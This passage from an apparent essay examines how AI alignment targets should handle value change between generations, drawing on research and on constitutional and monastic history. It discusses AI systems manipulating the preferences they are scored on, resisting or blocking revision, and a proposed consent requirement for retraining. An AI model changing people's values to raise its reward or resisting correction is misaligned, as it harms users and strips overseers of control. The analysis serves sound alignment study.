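The people of 2060 will probably say their values are better than those of 2030. Carlsmith explains in an essay on Hanson that this would prove little, because nearly everyone is glad of the values they ended up with. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from turning out that way.

Suppose that people approve of their new values 95% of the time after an improvement and 90% of the time after a decline. An observer who is initially 50% confident that a change was an improvement should be only 51% confident after learning that people approve of it. Disapproval is more informative, and should lower the observer's confidence to 33%.

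Carlsmith suggests starting by asking whether the ancient Greeks, after careful reflection, would be glad that they hadn't stopped later people from changing their values. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. The hopeful view is that a good explanation would have changed his mind, in which case preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson doubts that reflection would reconcile people so easily. In another debate that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that most people from the past would come to endorse most modern values once the shock had worn off. Hanson replied with a list of things that might still bother them, including the neglect of their gods, elders and family lines. He also said that argument is a fairly weak cause of value change. He may underrate it, given Strimling and colleagues' evidence that opinions with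 an argument advantage tend to spread. But both sides are guessing, because nobody can test how the conversation with Aristotle would go.

### Tests for endorsed change

To judge a change in values, overseers would need evidence they could collect. They could ask whether people had good reasons for changing their minds, whether anyone had manipulated them, whether well-informed holders of the old values would accept the change, and whether separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

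The table below applies these tests to abolition in Britain and to an imagined change in attitudes to AI. Suppose that in 2030 most people think developers may retrain an AI system however they like, and that by 2060 most think retraining a system without its consent is wrong. This change would matter a great deal to overseers, because retraining is one of the main ways to correct a system that misbehaves. Some careful people might welcome it. Carlsmith thinks retraining could resemble brainwashing if AI systems turn out to deserve moral concern.

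| Test | Abolition in Britain | Retraining AI only with its consent |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | Partly met: campaigners argued from cruelty and equality, but many also had something to gain | Met if evidence shows that AI systems have feelings, but not if people have only grown fond of them |
| No manipulation | Mostly met: slaveholders could and did answer back in public | Doubtful if people form their views by talking to the systems concerned |
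| Informed earlier holders would accept it | Probably met for many, who already sensed that slavery was wrong | Unknown unless people in 2030 record what would change their minds |
| Separate groups agree | Weakly met: the French campaign grew partly out of the British one | Weakly met if every country uses the same few models |

Judging a value change by the reasons given for it can mislead in both directions. Defenders of slavery also gave reasons, such as that it was acceptable to enslave people of another religion. People can also adopt a better view from mixed motives. Brown insists that ideals weren't enough to end slavery, and that abolition also had to seem useful to important people. A test that accepted only changes produced by pure argument would reject abolition. A more useful test is whether the reasons would persuade someone with nothing to gain.

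Manipulation is easiest to recognise among adults. Carlsmith's criteria for acceptable influence include whether people consent to it, understand what they are getting into and are free to refuse. He also prefers argument to direct interference with someone's brain. Neither an AI companion's influence on a child nor that of loving parents meets many of these criteria. They therefore work poorly for upbringing, which is one of the main ways generations come to differ.

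For AI, commercial pressure makes manipulation harder to rule out. In the debates that Lantz describes, Hanson suggested that customers would pay more for AI systems that seemed conscious, and that the easiest way to make a system seem conscious might be to make it conscious. The researcher Katja Grace doubted that buyers would think much about the ethics, and thought some might prefer machines without experiences. If Hanson is right about what customers want, but it is easier to build systems that only seem conscious, companies could convince the public that machines have feelings when they have none.

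Judging a change in values by whether earlier people would have accepted it can protect their mistakes. A committed slaveholder might have heard every argument against slavery and still refused to give it up, but that wouldn't show that abolition was wrong. The answer also depends on whom one asks, since enslaved people needed no persuading. Overseers in 2060 could ask surviving founders of the slow transition directly, but those founders would have lived with AI for thirty years, so their answers might reveal little about what they would have accepted in 2030.

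Agreement between groups is good evidence only if they reached it separately. A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared influences weaken it. If *n* groups have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they provide about as much information as this number of independent groups:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Twenty countries with a correlation of 0.1 count as about seven independent ones. If they all rely on similar AI models and the correlation rises to 0.5, they count as about two. Abolition has the same weakness as evidence, because countries influenced one another. A visit to London inspired the founder of the French antislavery society, and Britain used treaties, bribes and its navy to press other countries to end their slave trades.

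Even independent agreement can be wrong. Before the eighteenth century, slavery was accepted by societies on several continents, some of which had little or no contact with each other, so this test would have counted in slavery's favour. The test works better if it includes the people who bear the burdens of a practice. Enslaved people in many societies ran away or rebelled, and their reasons didn't depend on the abolitionist campaign in London. For retraining, the equivalent would be to ask the AI systems, but their developers could train them to give either answer.

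## Which generation's values an AI should follow

Even if overseers could tell a good change in values from a bad one, they would still have to decide what an AI system should do when values change. They could align it to the values held at one date, or to those of whoever was in charge at the time. More ambitious proposals would require the system to work out what people would want after careful reflection, forecast where moral opinion is heading, or accept whatever a fair procedure decides. Whichever rule they chose, the AI might influence the people whose values it was meant to follow.

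### The gap between founders and successors

In the medical example, public approval rose by 18 points in thirty years. A fixed target given to an AI system in 2030 would still match the founders' average view in 2060, but it would be 18 points away from the living public's. A tracking target would match the public of 2060 and be 18 points away from the founders. If developers chose a target between the two views, its distances from them would add up to 18 points.

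| Target | Distance from the founders in 2060 | Distance from the living in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in 2030 | 0 points | 18 points |
| Halfway | 9 points | 9 points |
| Tracking with a delay | about 12 points | about 6 points |
| Tracking without delay | 18 points | 0 points |
| Forecast of opinion in 2070 | 24 points | 6 points |

A compromise could still do less harm overall. If harm grows with the square of the distance between the AI's values and each generation's, matching either generation exactly does 18² = 324 units of harm, while a target halfway between them does 9² + 9² = 162. But this sum gives a mismatch with the founders, many of whom would be dead, the same weight as a mismatch with the people who have to live under the system.

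The best reason for a fixed target is that a whole society might go badly wrong. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested committing now to the values of humanity in 2026 as a limit on later change. The commenter reasoned that if nearly everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, an extreme ideology had probably taken over. But the commenter acknowledged that earlier civilisations would probably have used such a rule to make wives obey their husbands forever.

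A tracking target avoids that, but in practice it trails behind the people it follows. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled an AI assistant that keeps an estimate of its user's values and regularly moves it a fraction *λ* of the way towards the user's current ones. If those values change at a steady speed *v*, the estimate ends up behind them by:

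lag = *v* ÷ *λ*

If overseers' values shift by 0.6 points a year and an assistant closes a tenth of the gap each year (*λ* = 0.1), it lags them by 6 points. The lag would be only 1.2 points if the assistant closed half the gap each year.

The assistant can also hold its user back. In the model, changing circumstances call for changing values, and people adapt by closing a fraction *w* of the distance each year. Meanwhile the assistant pulls them towards its outdated estimate with strength *α*. In the long run, users trail behind their circumstances by:

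*v*(*α* + *λ*) ÷ (*λw*)

Suppose that circumstances change by 0.6 points a year and *w* is 0.05. Without an assistant, people trail circumstances by 12 points. With *α* and *λ* both at 0.1, they trail by 24 points, though this lag would take much longer than thirty years to fully develop. If the assistant learns faster, with *λ* at 0.5, the lag falls to 14.4 points. Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in circumstances. People whose assistant strongly influenced them stayed badly adapted but kept using it because it still agreed with them.

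The model assumes that circumstances determine which values work best, but this is not meant as a moral claim. People who resist the pressures of their time are sometimes right. Still, in the model, a target that tracks overseers' changing values can act partly like a fixed one without anybody choosing that.

Learning faster also raises the risk of mistaking noise for a change in values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same pair of patients came up again, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning, while others seemed to vary at random. An AI system should presumably follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one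 that comes from tiredness, but it can't distinguish them from people's choices alone.

Random changes mostly cancel out in a large electorate, but not in a small council. If nine members split 5 to 4 on a question, and each has a 15% chance of answering differently when asked again next week, the council's decision would flip about 35% of the time. A tracking target that followed every vote of such a council would often change by chance, even when the members' values had not changed.

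### What people would want after reflection

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they understood more, rather than at the values of the founders or their successors. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his decision but follow what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

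*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an AI system that would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agreed, and it would need much stronger agreement to impose something specific than to prevent something. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

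Extrapolated volition resembles endorsed change, except that a machine would predict the endorsement. Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard the result would be to explain to the person. In his example, Fred wants a diamond but chooses the wrong box. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the result once told which box holds the diamond. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before he agreed. At a long distance, he wouldn't understand the result.

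Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, considers what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence. If they had given it their own values, it might have spent eternity arranging glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to follow the values it predicted people would hold a thousand years later would also have been unsafe, because the AI's own actions would affect those values and people might have accidentally ruined their minds in the meantime. The Greeks would have needed a rule for telling which changes in values were improvements, such as those that come from learning facts or hearing more arguments.

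This proposal could appeal to the founders of a slow transition, because people who disagree about the answer can still agree on the question, just as two scientists who dispute the mass of an electron can both accept an experiment to measure it. Arbital presents the proposal partly as something people can agree on now and leave for others to carry out with a later AI.

However, the calculation has to start from somebody's wishes. Arbital would start from everyone alive when the system runs, including small children and people who have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead because the living are a simple group to agree on, and because the dead can't object. The system could still count the dead if the living would want that on reflection. A commenter there replied that no starting group is obvious, since others could argue for everyone who has ever lived, or for future generations.

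The starting group would change during a long restraint. About half of the adults whose wishes counted in 2060 would not have been adults in 2030. Whether this matters depends on how far reflection brings people together. If it removed 80% of the 18-point difference between the two generations, the choice of starting date would change the result by only 3.6 points. If it removed 20%, the choice would change the result by 14.4 points, and the founders would still have to choose between their own values and their successors'. Nobody knows whether 80% or 20% is closer to the truth.

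Overseers would also have to decide whether to check the result before acting on it. If the Greeks had looked, they might have cancelled the plan in horror at the lack of glorious deaths, but if they had refused to look, they might have missed a fatal error in the machine. Such errors are easy to make. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning to the Arbital page about a method of combining people's wishes in which negotiations start from a lottery to choose a dictator. If 1% of people sincerely wanted everyone else to suffer, they could demand enormous concessions for giving up their chance of winning. Arbital advises against using extrapolated volition for a first powerful AI because it is hard to get right. A slow transition would allow more time to work on it, but few overseers could safely rely on it today.

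### Betting on the direction of moral change

If values have been improving, developers might instead try to learn the pattern from history. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st, using texts from that century, to stand in for the people of the time. They then gave AI systems three tasks. The first was to follow values from century to century, and the second was to anticipate later values. In the third, the AI also influenced the simulated people, and the researchers compared the path those people's values took with actual history.

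Researchers compared plain tracking, which follows people's current values, with two methods that extrapolate from past changes. When they trained the AI through a separate model of people's preferences, the more elaborate extrapolation scored 29.5 at anticipating later values, against 23.3 for the best tracking method. When they trained it on the preferences directly, tracking scored higher, 31.7 to 30.1. The simpler extrapolation never came first. So extrapolation didn't reliably get closer to future values than tracking did.

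Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Nearly all the texts were in English, and the models reproduced historical trends only to a limited extent. Each step also covered a century, so we can learn little from the results about a thirty-year restraint.

The project's scoring rules for anticipation and influence give more credit for resembling later centuries, so in effect they treat later values as better, although the designers say they assume no particular direction of moral progress. An AI system trained this way in a century of growing cruelty would learn to be crueler than the people of its time. In the 18-point example, a target set ten years ahead of the living would be 6 points past them and 24 points from the founders. It would satisfy neither generation and would suit only the people of 2070, if the trend continued.

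### A procedure instead of a set of values

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, rather than with any fixed set of human values. In a slow transition, founders could fix who takes part and how they decide, and leave the choice of principles to their successors. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) considers Gabriel and Keeling's proposal more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that people then have to agree on what a fair process is.

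The objection matters because a procedure's details can decide how long the founders' values last. Suppose that 40% of overseers favour changing the target in 2030, and that support rises by 0.6 points a year. The change would pass after about 17 years under simple majority rule, 44 years with a two-thirds requirement, and 58 years with the three-quarters that the whaling commission requires. A very high threshold makes a procedure close to a fixed target, while a low one makes it close to a tracking target. Unlike either kind of target, though, a procedure lets people who lose a vote see how they lost and try again.

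### When the AI can change the values it follows

An AI system with any of these targets might find it easier to change people than to serve them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. In the standard model of decision-making, an AI system chooses actions to get the highest total score from a fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on a person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. The same action may then score badly by the person's standards before the change and well by their standards afterwards. Often no plan is best by both standards, and the mathematics can't determine which one should count.

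In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he would rate seeing them at −100. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates seeing them at +100. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and the system plans for three days. The table applies the eight rules they compare.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | Score for three days of conspiracy theories | What the system does |
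|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows them |
| Final | Bob's at the end, applied to every day | 300 | Shows them |
| Initial | Bob's at the start, applied to every day | −300 | Nothing |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the AI | −300 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's on each day, but the AI may not affect how his views develop | Not allowed | Nothing |
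| Short-sighted | Bob's now, counting only the next step | −100 | Nothing |
| Privileged | Those of one version of Bob, chosen as correct | −300 or 300 | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of Bob must find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | −300 and 300 | Nothing |

Suppose instead that Bob has a severe phobia and the system can encourage him to get treatment. He hates the idea at first and is grateful after the first session, with the same ratings as in the conspiracy theory example. The five rules that protected him from conspiracy theories now keep him from getting help. No rule that uses only the ratings can allow the treatment and forbid the conspiracy theories, so somebody has to judge whether the change is good for him.

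The initial rule, which corresponds to a fixed target, doesn't always protect people either. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories and would draw him back to them if he lost interest. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him while he is miserable. So a fixed target can give an AI system an incentive to change people's values, even away from the values it serves.

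Real-time scoring corresponds to a tracking target, and it becomes more dangerous the further ahead the system plans. Suppose that a system that makes its overseers easier to please loses 100 points of their approval now and gains 5 points every year afterwards. The gains take twenty years to make up for the loss, so a system that plans thirty years ahead will do it, but one that plans ten years ahead won't. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of cases. Making the system short-sighted doesn't fully remove the danger, because clickbait, for example, works immediately and does its damage later.

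Carroll and colleagues think the model could extend to the combined preferences of a society. In that case, an AI system might raise its score without changing anyone's mind, for instance by helping an agency recruit people who already liked the system's decisions. Checks for manipulation of individuals would not detect this.

Later work has looked for a rule that neither permits manipulation nor prevents the AI from acting. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that the unambiguous-improvement rule would often recommend doing nothing. They would let an AI system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person. One limit concerns conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, and another how much the person would regret the outcome at the end. The regret test has the same weakness as the final rule, because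 Bob the conspiracy theorist has no regrets. His case would have to be ruled out by the separate limits they propose on manipulation and false beliefs, and nobody has yet shown how to measure either reliably.

Großmann separates three problems that discussions of alignment often treat as one. The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. The dynamic problem is that the target changes, perhaps because of the AI. On the hospital-bed question, overseers might agree that the sickest should come first and know exactly how accurate the system is. They would still face the dynamic problem, because their successors might come to prefer a different rule after years of using the system.

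Großmann concludes that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, and criticises the view that AI development should stop until somebody has. This is a fair warning about setting conditions for ending a slow transition, because a system that passed an alignment test in 2045 could fail it in 2060 only because its overseers' values had changed. Alignment still has meaning when values change, since overseers can test a system against the target of a given date. Großmann recommends judging systems by a target set beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time. This would at least let overseers tell whether the system had changed or their own values had.

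### Binding a later self

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people may commit their later selves to values they might lose. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young 19th-century Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but worries that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke it.

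In an example of Derek Parfit's, a young Russian nobleman plans to give away the land he will inherit, and asks his wife to promise that she will hold him to the plan even if he later changes his mind. When he does, she may well feel that only the young man she made the promise to could release her from it. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees, so it can make sense to treat the older man almost as a different person. Founders who give an AI system a fixed target are asking it to act like the wife. They expect their successors to be tempted to change the target, and they want the system to refuse.

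The argument is weaker when it involves two different people. If the older Russian is almost a different person, the land he inherits almost belongs to someone else, and the young man has little right to give it away. The overseers of 2060 would be different people from the founders and would never have held their ideals, so nobody could accuse them of betraying their younger selves.

The peasants' claim does carry over. They have an interest in the land whichever version of the Russian is in charge, and it would be wrong to take the land back after they had built their lives on it. Similarly, founders have a better case for binding their successors when a rule protects other people, such as a minority that a later majority might want to use AI to persecute. Their case is weaker for a rule about how much medical work machines should do, because the successors would mainly be deciding about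 their own lives.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a less drastic approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of what their past, present and expected future selves value. Suppose an AI's target were set this way across generations, harm grew with the square of the distance between the target and each generation's values, and values kept moving at 0.6 points a year. The people of 2060 would be 18 points from the founders' position, and those of 2090 would be 36 points from it. The best target is then the weighted average of the three positions. If 2060 is the present, equal weights put the target at 18, which matches the values of the living because the founders and the people of 2090 are equally far from them in opposite directions. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% for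 past, present and future put it at 12.6.

Weighting is easier to justify within one life than across generations. A person benefits from sacrifices their past self made, and shares memories and plans with that self. Generations share some projects too, but nobody can ask a dead founder to trade one concern for another, as a person can with their own old ambitions. Giving weight to future people also raises Carroll and colleagues' problem again, because an AI system could improve its score by influencing what those people will want. Pettigrew's approach therefore works better as a reminder to consider absent people than as a formula for a powerful AI to maximise.

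### Binding a later generation

Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued about whether one generation may bind the next. In September 1789, Jefferson wrote to Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but must not use it up or control it after death. From French mortality tables, he calculated that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time, and that enforcing one for longer was an act of force, not of right.

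People live longer now, so Jefferson's nineteen-year limit would be about thirty years today and would expire at the end of a three-decade restraint. In the running example, a target that expired after nineteen years would by then be 11.4 points away from the values of living people, and one that lasted thirty years would be 18 points away.

Madison replied in February 1790 that a government which kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each expiry would invite a dangerous struggle over what came next. He added that some debts, such as those from the American Revolution, benefit the people who inherit them. He also thought that people tacitly consent to the laws they grow up with, unless a majority objects. Without tacit consent, he argued, every new adult would have to approve every law, and even majority rule would have no basis.

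Madison's point about dangerous gaps applies strongly to AI. If an alignment target or a restraint lapsed on a set date, whoever moved fastest could exploit the confusion, perhaps irreversibly. His point about debts applies in part. If the founders had given up decades of benefits from AI to keep their successors safe, the successors would owe them something, though more plausibly to finish the transition carefully than to obey them on every question. Jefferson's scheme also treats a generation as a block that arrives and leaves together, but people are born and die every day, so no particular renewal date has special authority.

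Tacit consent is much less convincing for AI. Jefferson had already argued that a power to repeal a law isn't as good as an expiry date, because factions and other obstacles can prevent repeal. The whaling moratorium supports his point, since it survived a majority against it. A superintelligence could block repeal entirely. Americans who disliked Madison's constitution could amend it or, at worst, rebel. People born under a machine that enforced a fixed target and could prevent its own revision would have neither option, so their silence would not count as consent. Their silence would also mean little under a tracking target if the machine had helped to shape their opinions.

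The founders' strongest claim is therefore quite narrow. They may reasonably require their successors to protect people whom a later majority could harm, and to follow an orderly procedure when changing anything else. But the successors need a realistic way to change those rules too, because the founders could be wrong about whom to protect, as Jefferson and Madison were in 1789, when both owned slaves.

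## What could limit or steer the change

Founders who want their successors to protect certain people, and to change everything else in an orderly way, can write rules, choose who comes next, set expiry dates, leave records, or one day store their judgment in machines. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from institutions unrelated to AI, such as national constitutions, abbeys and charities.

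### Written charters and amendment rules

A written charter works mainly by making clear to everyone what counts as a breach. If a president stays past a written term limit, opponents can unite over the violation, whereas a president who ignores a custom may face scattered complaints. Founders often make a charter hard to amend in the hope that it will last.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, collected data on 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789. The average one lasted 17 years, and by their estimate only 19% last 50 years. So the typical constitution would not last through a thirty-year restraint on AI.

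Making a constitution hard to amend seems to shorten its life. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution was to amend by looking at its amendment procedures, such as how many bodies had to agree and how large a majority they needed. After allowing for wars, coups and other influences, they found that a constitution that was easier to amend than most had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was harder to amend than most.

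Their explanation is that a leader who runs into a constitutional limit can either amend the constitution or replace it. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted another term got amendments. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, but he declared it void in 1937 and replaced it. Replacement usually preserves much less of what the founders chose than amendment does. Across 92 features, constitutions correlated at 0.98 with their earlier text after a year of amendments, but new constitutions correlated at only 0.53 with the ones they replaced.

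A flexible constitution lasts partly because it can be amended, though. If amendments continued at that rate, the correlation would fall to about 0.55 after thirty years (0.98<sup>30</sup>), almost as low as after a single replacement. But the successors would at least have made the change in small steps that they could debate and reverse.

The case against rigid rules is not conclusive. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend*, a law review article, cites a ranking that puts the American and Australian constitutions among the hardest to amend. The American one has lasted more than 230 years and the Australian one more than 120. But in the National Constitution Center's *Amendment Reform Transcript*, a speaker recalled an older ranking that put the US second to Yugoslavia, which has since broken up. Ginsburg and Melton themselves later found, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment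 Rule Matter at All* (2014), that a country's habit of amending predicts constitutional change better than the formal rule does.

Norway's constitution is flexible, but amending it takes time. An amendment must be proposed soon after one general election, and parliament can vote on it only after the next. *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, also by Ginsburg and Melton, credits flexibility for the document's survival over 200 years. According to The Local, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years. A similar delay might suit an AI treaty better than the consensus rule in MIRI's draft. It would keep a temporary majority from rushing a change through, but still give a frustrated member an alternative to leaving the treaty the way Japan left the whaling commission.

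Another drawback of rigid rules is that officials who can't amend a text may reinterpret it instead. Balkinization's *Why Amendment Difficulty Matters* (2023) argues that American leaders made this mistake in the 1930s, when they expanded the powers of federal agencies without amending the Constitution. Opponents still cite the lack of an amendment when they challenge those agencies in court. An AI oversight body that quietly reinterpreted "safe enough" would be open to the same challenge, even if the new reading was better.

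### Long terms and chosen successors

Founders can also slow the arrival of new overseers by staggering their terms. If a board has twelve members with twelve-year terms and one term ends each year, a new government that fills every vacancy needs seven years to appoint a majority. If all the terms ended together, it could replace the whole board at once. As with any insulation, staggering helps the founders only while the members' own values stay the same.

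If sitting members choose the new ones, governments have no direct say in who joins, but divisions within the board matter more. A 7–5 majority that always chose people from its own side would hold all twelve seats within twelve years.

Benedictine abbeys have selected their own members for more than a thousand years. A candidate first lives with the monks for a few months, then spends a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows. The monks then vote on whether to admit him for life. They also elect their abbot.

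Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008), in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, traced all 133 Benedictine abbeys that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. Leaving out the years before 1000 and counting reopened houses separately, they found 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years. Outside forces such as the Reformation and secularisation closed 53%, and about 26% closed because of what economists call agency problems, in which the people running an institution neglect its purpose or serve themselves. That is roughly one such closure for every 1,700 years of an abbey's life, or less than a 2% chance in thirty years.

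This record is impressive, but it includes only failures bad enough to end a monastery. Monks argued for centuries over how much they should work, pray and own, and some houses went through long periods of luxury. Rost and colleagues think the monks' shared rule, a short book attributed to St Benedict, repeatedly brought them back to its standards. There was also no comparison group of similar communities that chose their members differently, so the selection process may deserve less credit than the rule or the monks' faith.

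Some of the abbeys' stability comes with drawbacks that an oversight body shouldn't accept. Rost and colleagues warn that close-knit groups with strong common values tend to dismiss outsiders' ideas and rely too much on a few respected members. Lifelong commitment also makes it hard for unhappy members to leave. In an agency that judges AI, the person who doesn't fit in may be the one who notices a problem.

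### Founders' instructions and expiry dates

Charitable foundations often outlive their founders by generations, so their histories are evidence of whether instructions alone can preserve a purpose. The Ford Foundation is the usual cautionary example. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set it up in 1936 for "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". According to the foundation's own history, the trustees adopted a committee's plan in 1949 to turn it from a local charity into an international one that would promote peace, democracy and education.

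Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, helped bring about this change but resigned from the board in 1976, complaining that the foundation's staff seemed to have forgotten it was "a creature of capitalism." *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their estrangement*, by family member Ford and foundation president Walker, describes a separation of about forty years. No Ford rejoined the board until 2019.

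Conservative critics present this as a foundation betraying its donor. Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, objects that nobody can depart from an intention the donor never stated. He also quotes Henry Ford II, who in 1973 blamed himself for losing control by enlarging the board. The Capital Research Center, an advocacy group, replies that Fleishman ignores a dispute over the Henry Ford Hospital, which the foundation at first refused to support. Both points seem fair. Ford could feel that the staff had disregarded his family's wishes, but the charter contained nothing he could hold them to. The founders of an AI restraint would be in much the same position if their standard were "safe enough".

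More exact instructions bring other problems. For centuries, property owners in the Middle East paid for schools, fountains and other services through an endowment called a waqf, whose manager was supposed to follow the founder's directions to the letter. Kuran, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, reports that people often got around these directions, but that this eroded the system's legitimacy and was no substitute for the legal flexibility of corporations. Kuran (2013), in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*, also argues that organisations tied to a founder's fixed purposes couldn't join lasting political coalitions, and that this helped delay democracy in the region for a millennium.

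The American industrialist John M. Olin drew a different lesson from Ford's resignation. He told his fellow trustees to spend all of his foundation's money within their working lives, so that no stranger could redirect it. Closing an institution limits drift and can suit a charity with a fixed sum to spend, but an oversight body can't close just because its founders are retiring.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Jefferson wanted this for every law, but Madison feared the gaps that expired laws would leave. Sunset clauses are risky for a restraint on AI because it would have to survive every vote. Even with a 90% chance of renewal every three years, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting thirty years (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

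The same arithmetic makes sunset clauses more attractive for exceptions. If a fast track for medical systems lapsed every five years unless the council renewed it, and renewal had an 80% chance each time, the fast track would have about a one-in-four chance of lasting thirty years (0.8<sup>6</sup>). But each renewal takes time and gives lobbyists another chance to influence the decision. Officials may also come to renew everything automatically. A scheduled review with no expiry date avoids the risk of a gap between expiry and renewal, but it leaves the exception in place if the reviewers don't act.

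### Measuring how far overseers have moved

Reviews are also of limited use if the reviewers have drifted along with everyone else. The abbeys partly address this by having monks from other houses inspect their finances, discipline and personal relationships every four or five years, using interviews and questionnaires. Rost and colleagues say these visits are mainly meant to make the community reflect, rather than to control it. In *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures*, Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues (2014) studied the visits using surveys and interviews in 96 religious communities and recommended combining several kinds of control.

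An AI treaty could go further and have separate bodies in different cultures judge the same systems without seeing one another's rulings. If bodies that used to agree started to disagree, at least one must have changed its standard. But comparing their rulings would miss any change they shared. If one body's standard rises from 40 to 58 and another's from 40 to 52, the gap between them is only 6 points, although the first has risen by 18. Overseers who relied on the same AI models might all change in the same way, leaving no gap.

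A third body would help identify which of the other two had changed, but it would need its own expert staff and would give more people access to secrets. The bodies would also need a rule for disagreements. The strictest body decides if all of them must approve a system, and the most lenient decides if one approval is enough.

Archived judgments could also reveal shared drift. In 2030 the founders would rule on perhaps 200 standard cases, write down their reasons and what would change their minds, and seal the file. In 2045 their successors would rule on the same cases before reading the founders' answers. Bailey's scores for the US Supreme Court similarly draw on justices' opinions of earlier cases.

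Some answers would differ because people waver, not because their values have changed. If the founders approved 80 of the 200 cases and each answer had a 15% chance of flipping at random, on average 12 approvals would become refusals and 18 refusals would become approvals. Approval would rise from 40% to about 43%, give or take 2.5 points, without any change in values. A rise to 58% would therefore be clear evidence of a shift in values, but a rise to 45% would be very weak evidence.

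Regular surveys could do the same for the public, if the questions hold the facts fixed and the wording and method stay the same. Both devices are cheap compared with almost anything else an AI treaty would require. Their main weakness is that they only measure change. Successors who discovered they had become more permissive might decide, perhaps rightly, that the founders had been too nervous. The standard cases would also become outdated, since people in 2030 can't write cases about systems nobody has imagined yet.

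### Small steps and fixed lines

Overseers can know exactly how far their values have shifted and still let them shift further. Scott Alexander explains why with a thought experiment in his blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. But he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity.

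Gandhi plans to stop after five pills, at 95% of his original reluctance to kill. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism and thinks 90% would be fine. The 90% Gandhi feels the same about 85%. If every version accepts a successor a little more violent than himself, Gandhi ends up a killer, although the original Gandhi would have refused to become one at any price.

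Good intentions fail here because each step changes the person who judges the next one. Alexander's solution is a fixed line that Gandhi chooses while he still has his original values. Gandhi could give his most precious possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The exact position of the line is somewhat arbitrary, but the line has to be easy to recognise, like the 14-day limit on embryo research, so that crossing it is plainly different from taking another small step.

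A limit of this kind could have stopped the oversight body whose tolerated failure rate started at 1 in 10,000 and rose by 10% a year. If the founders had ruled out any rate above 1 in 5,000, the eighth increase would have exceeded the limit.

The line needs someone like Gandhi's friend to enforce it, whereas NASA's managers could waive their own constraint on shuttle launches. A line can also be in the wrong place and block changes that everybody would welcome. Not every exception leads to further ones. Alexander mentions that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without obvious harm to free speech in general, perhaps because the exception itself became a recognised line. A fixed line is most useful where each concession makes people more willing to grant the next.

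### Storing the founders' judgment in machines

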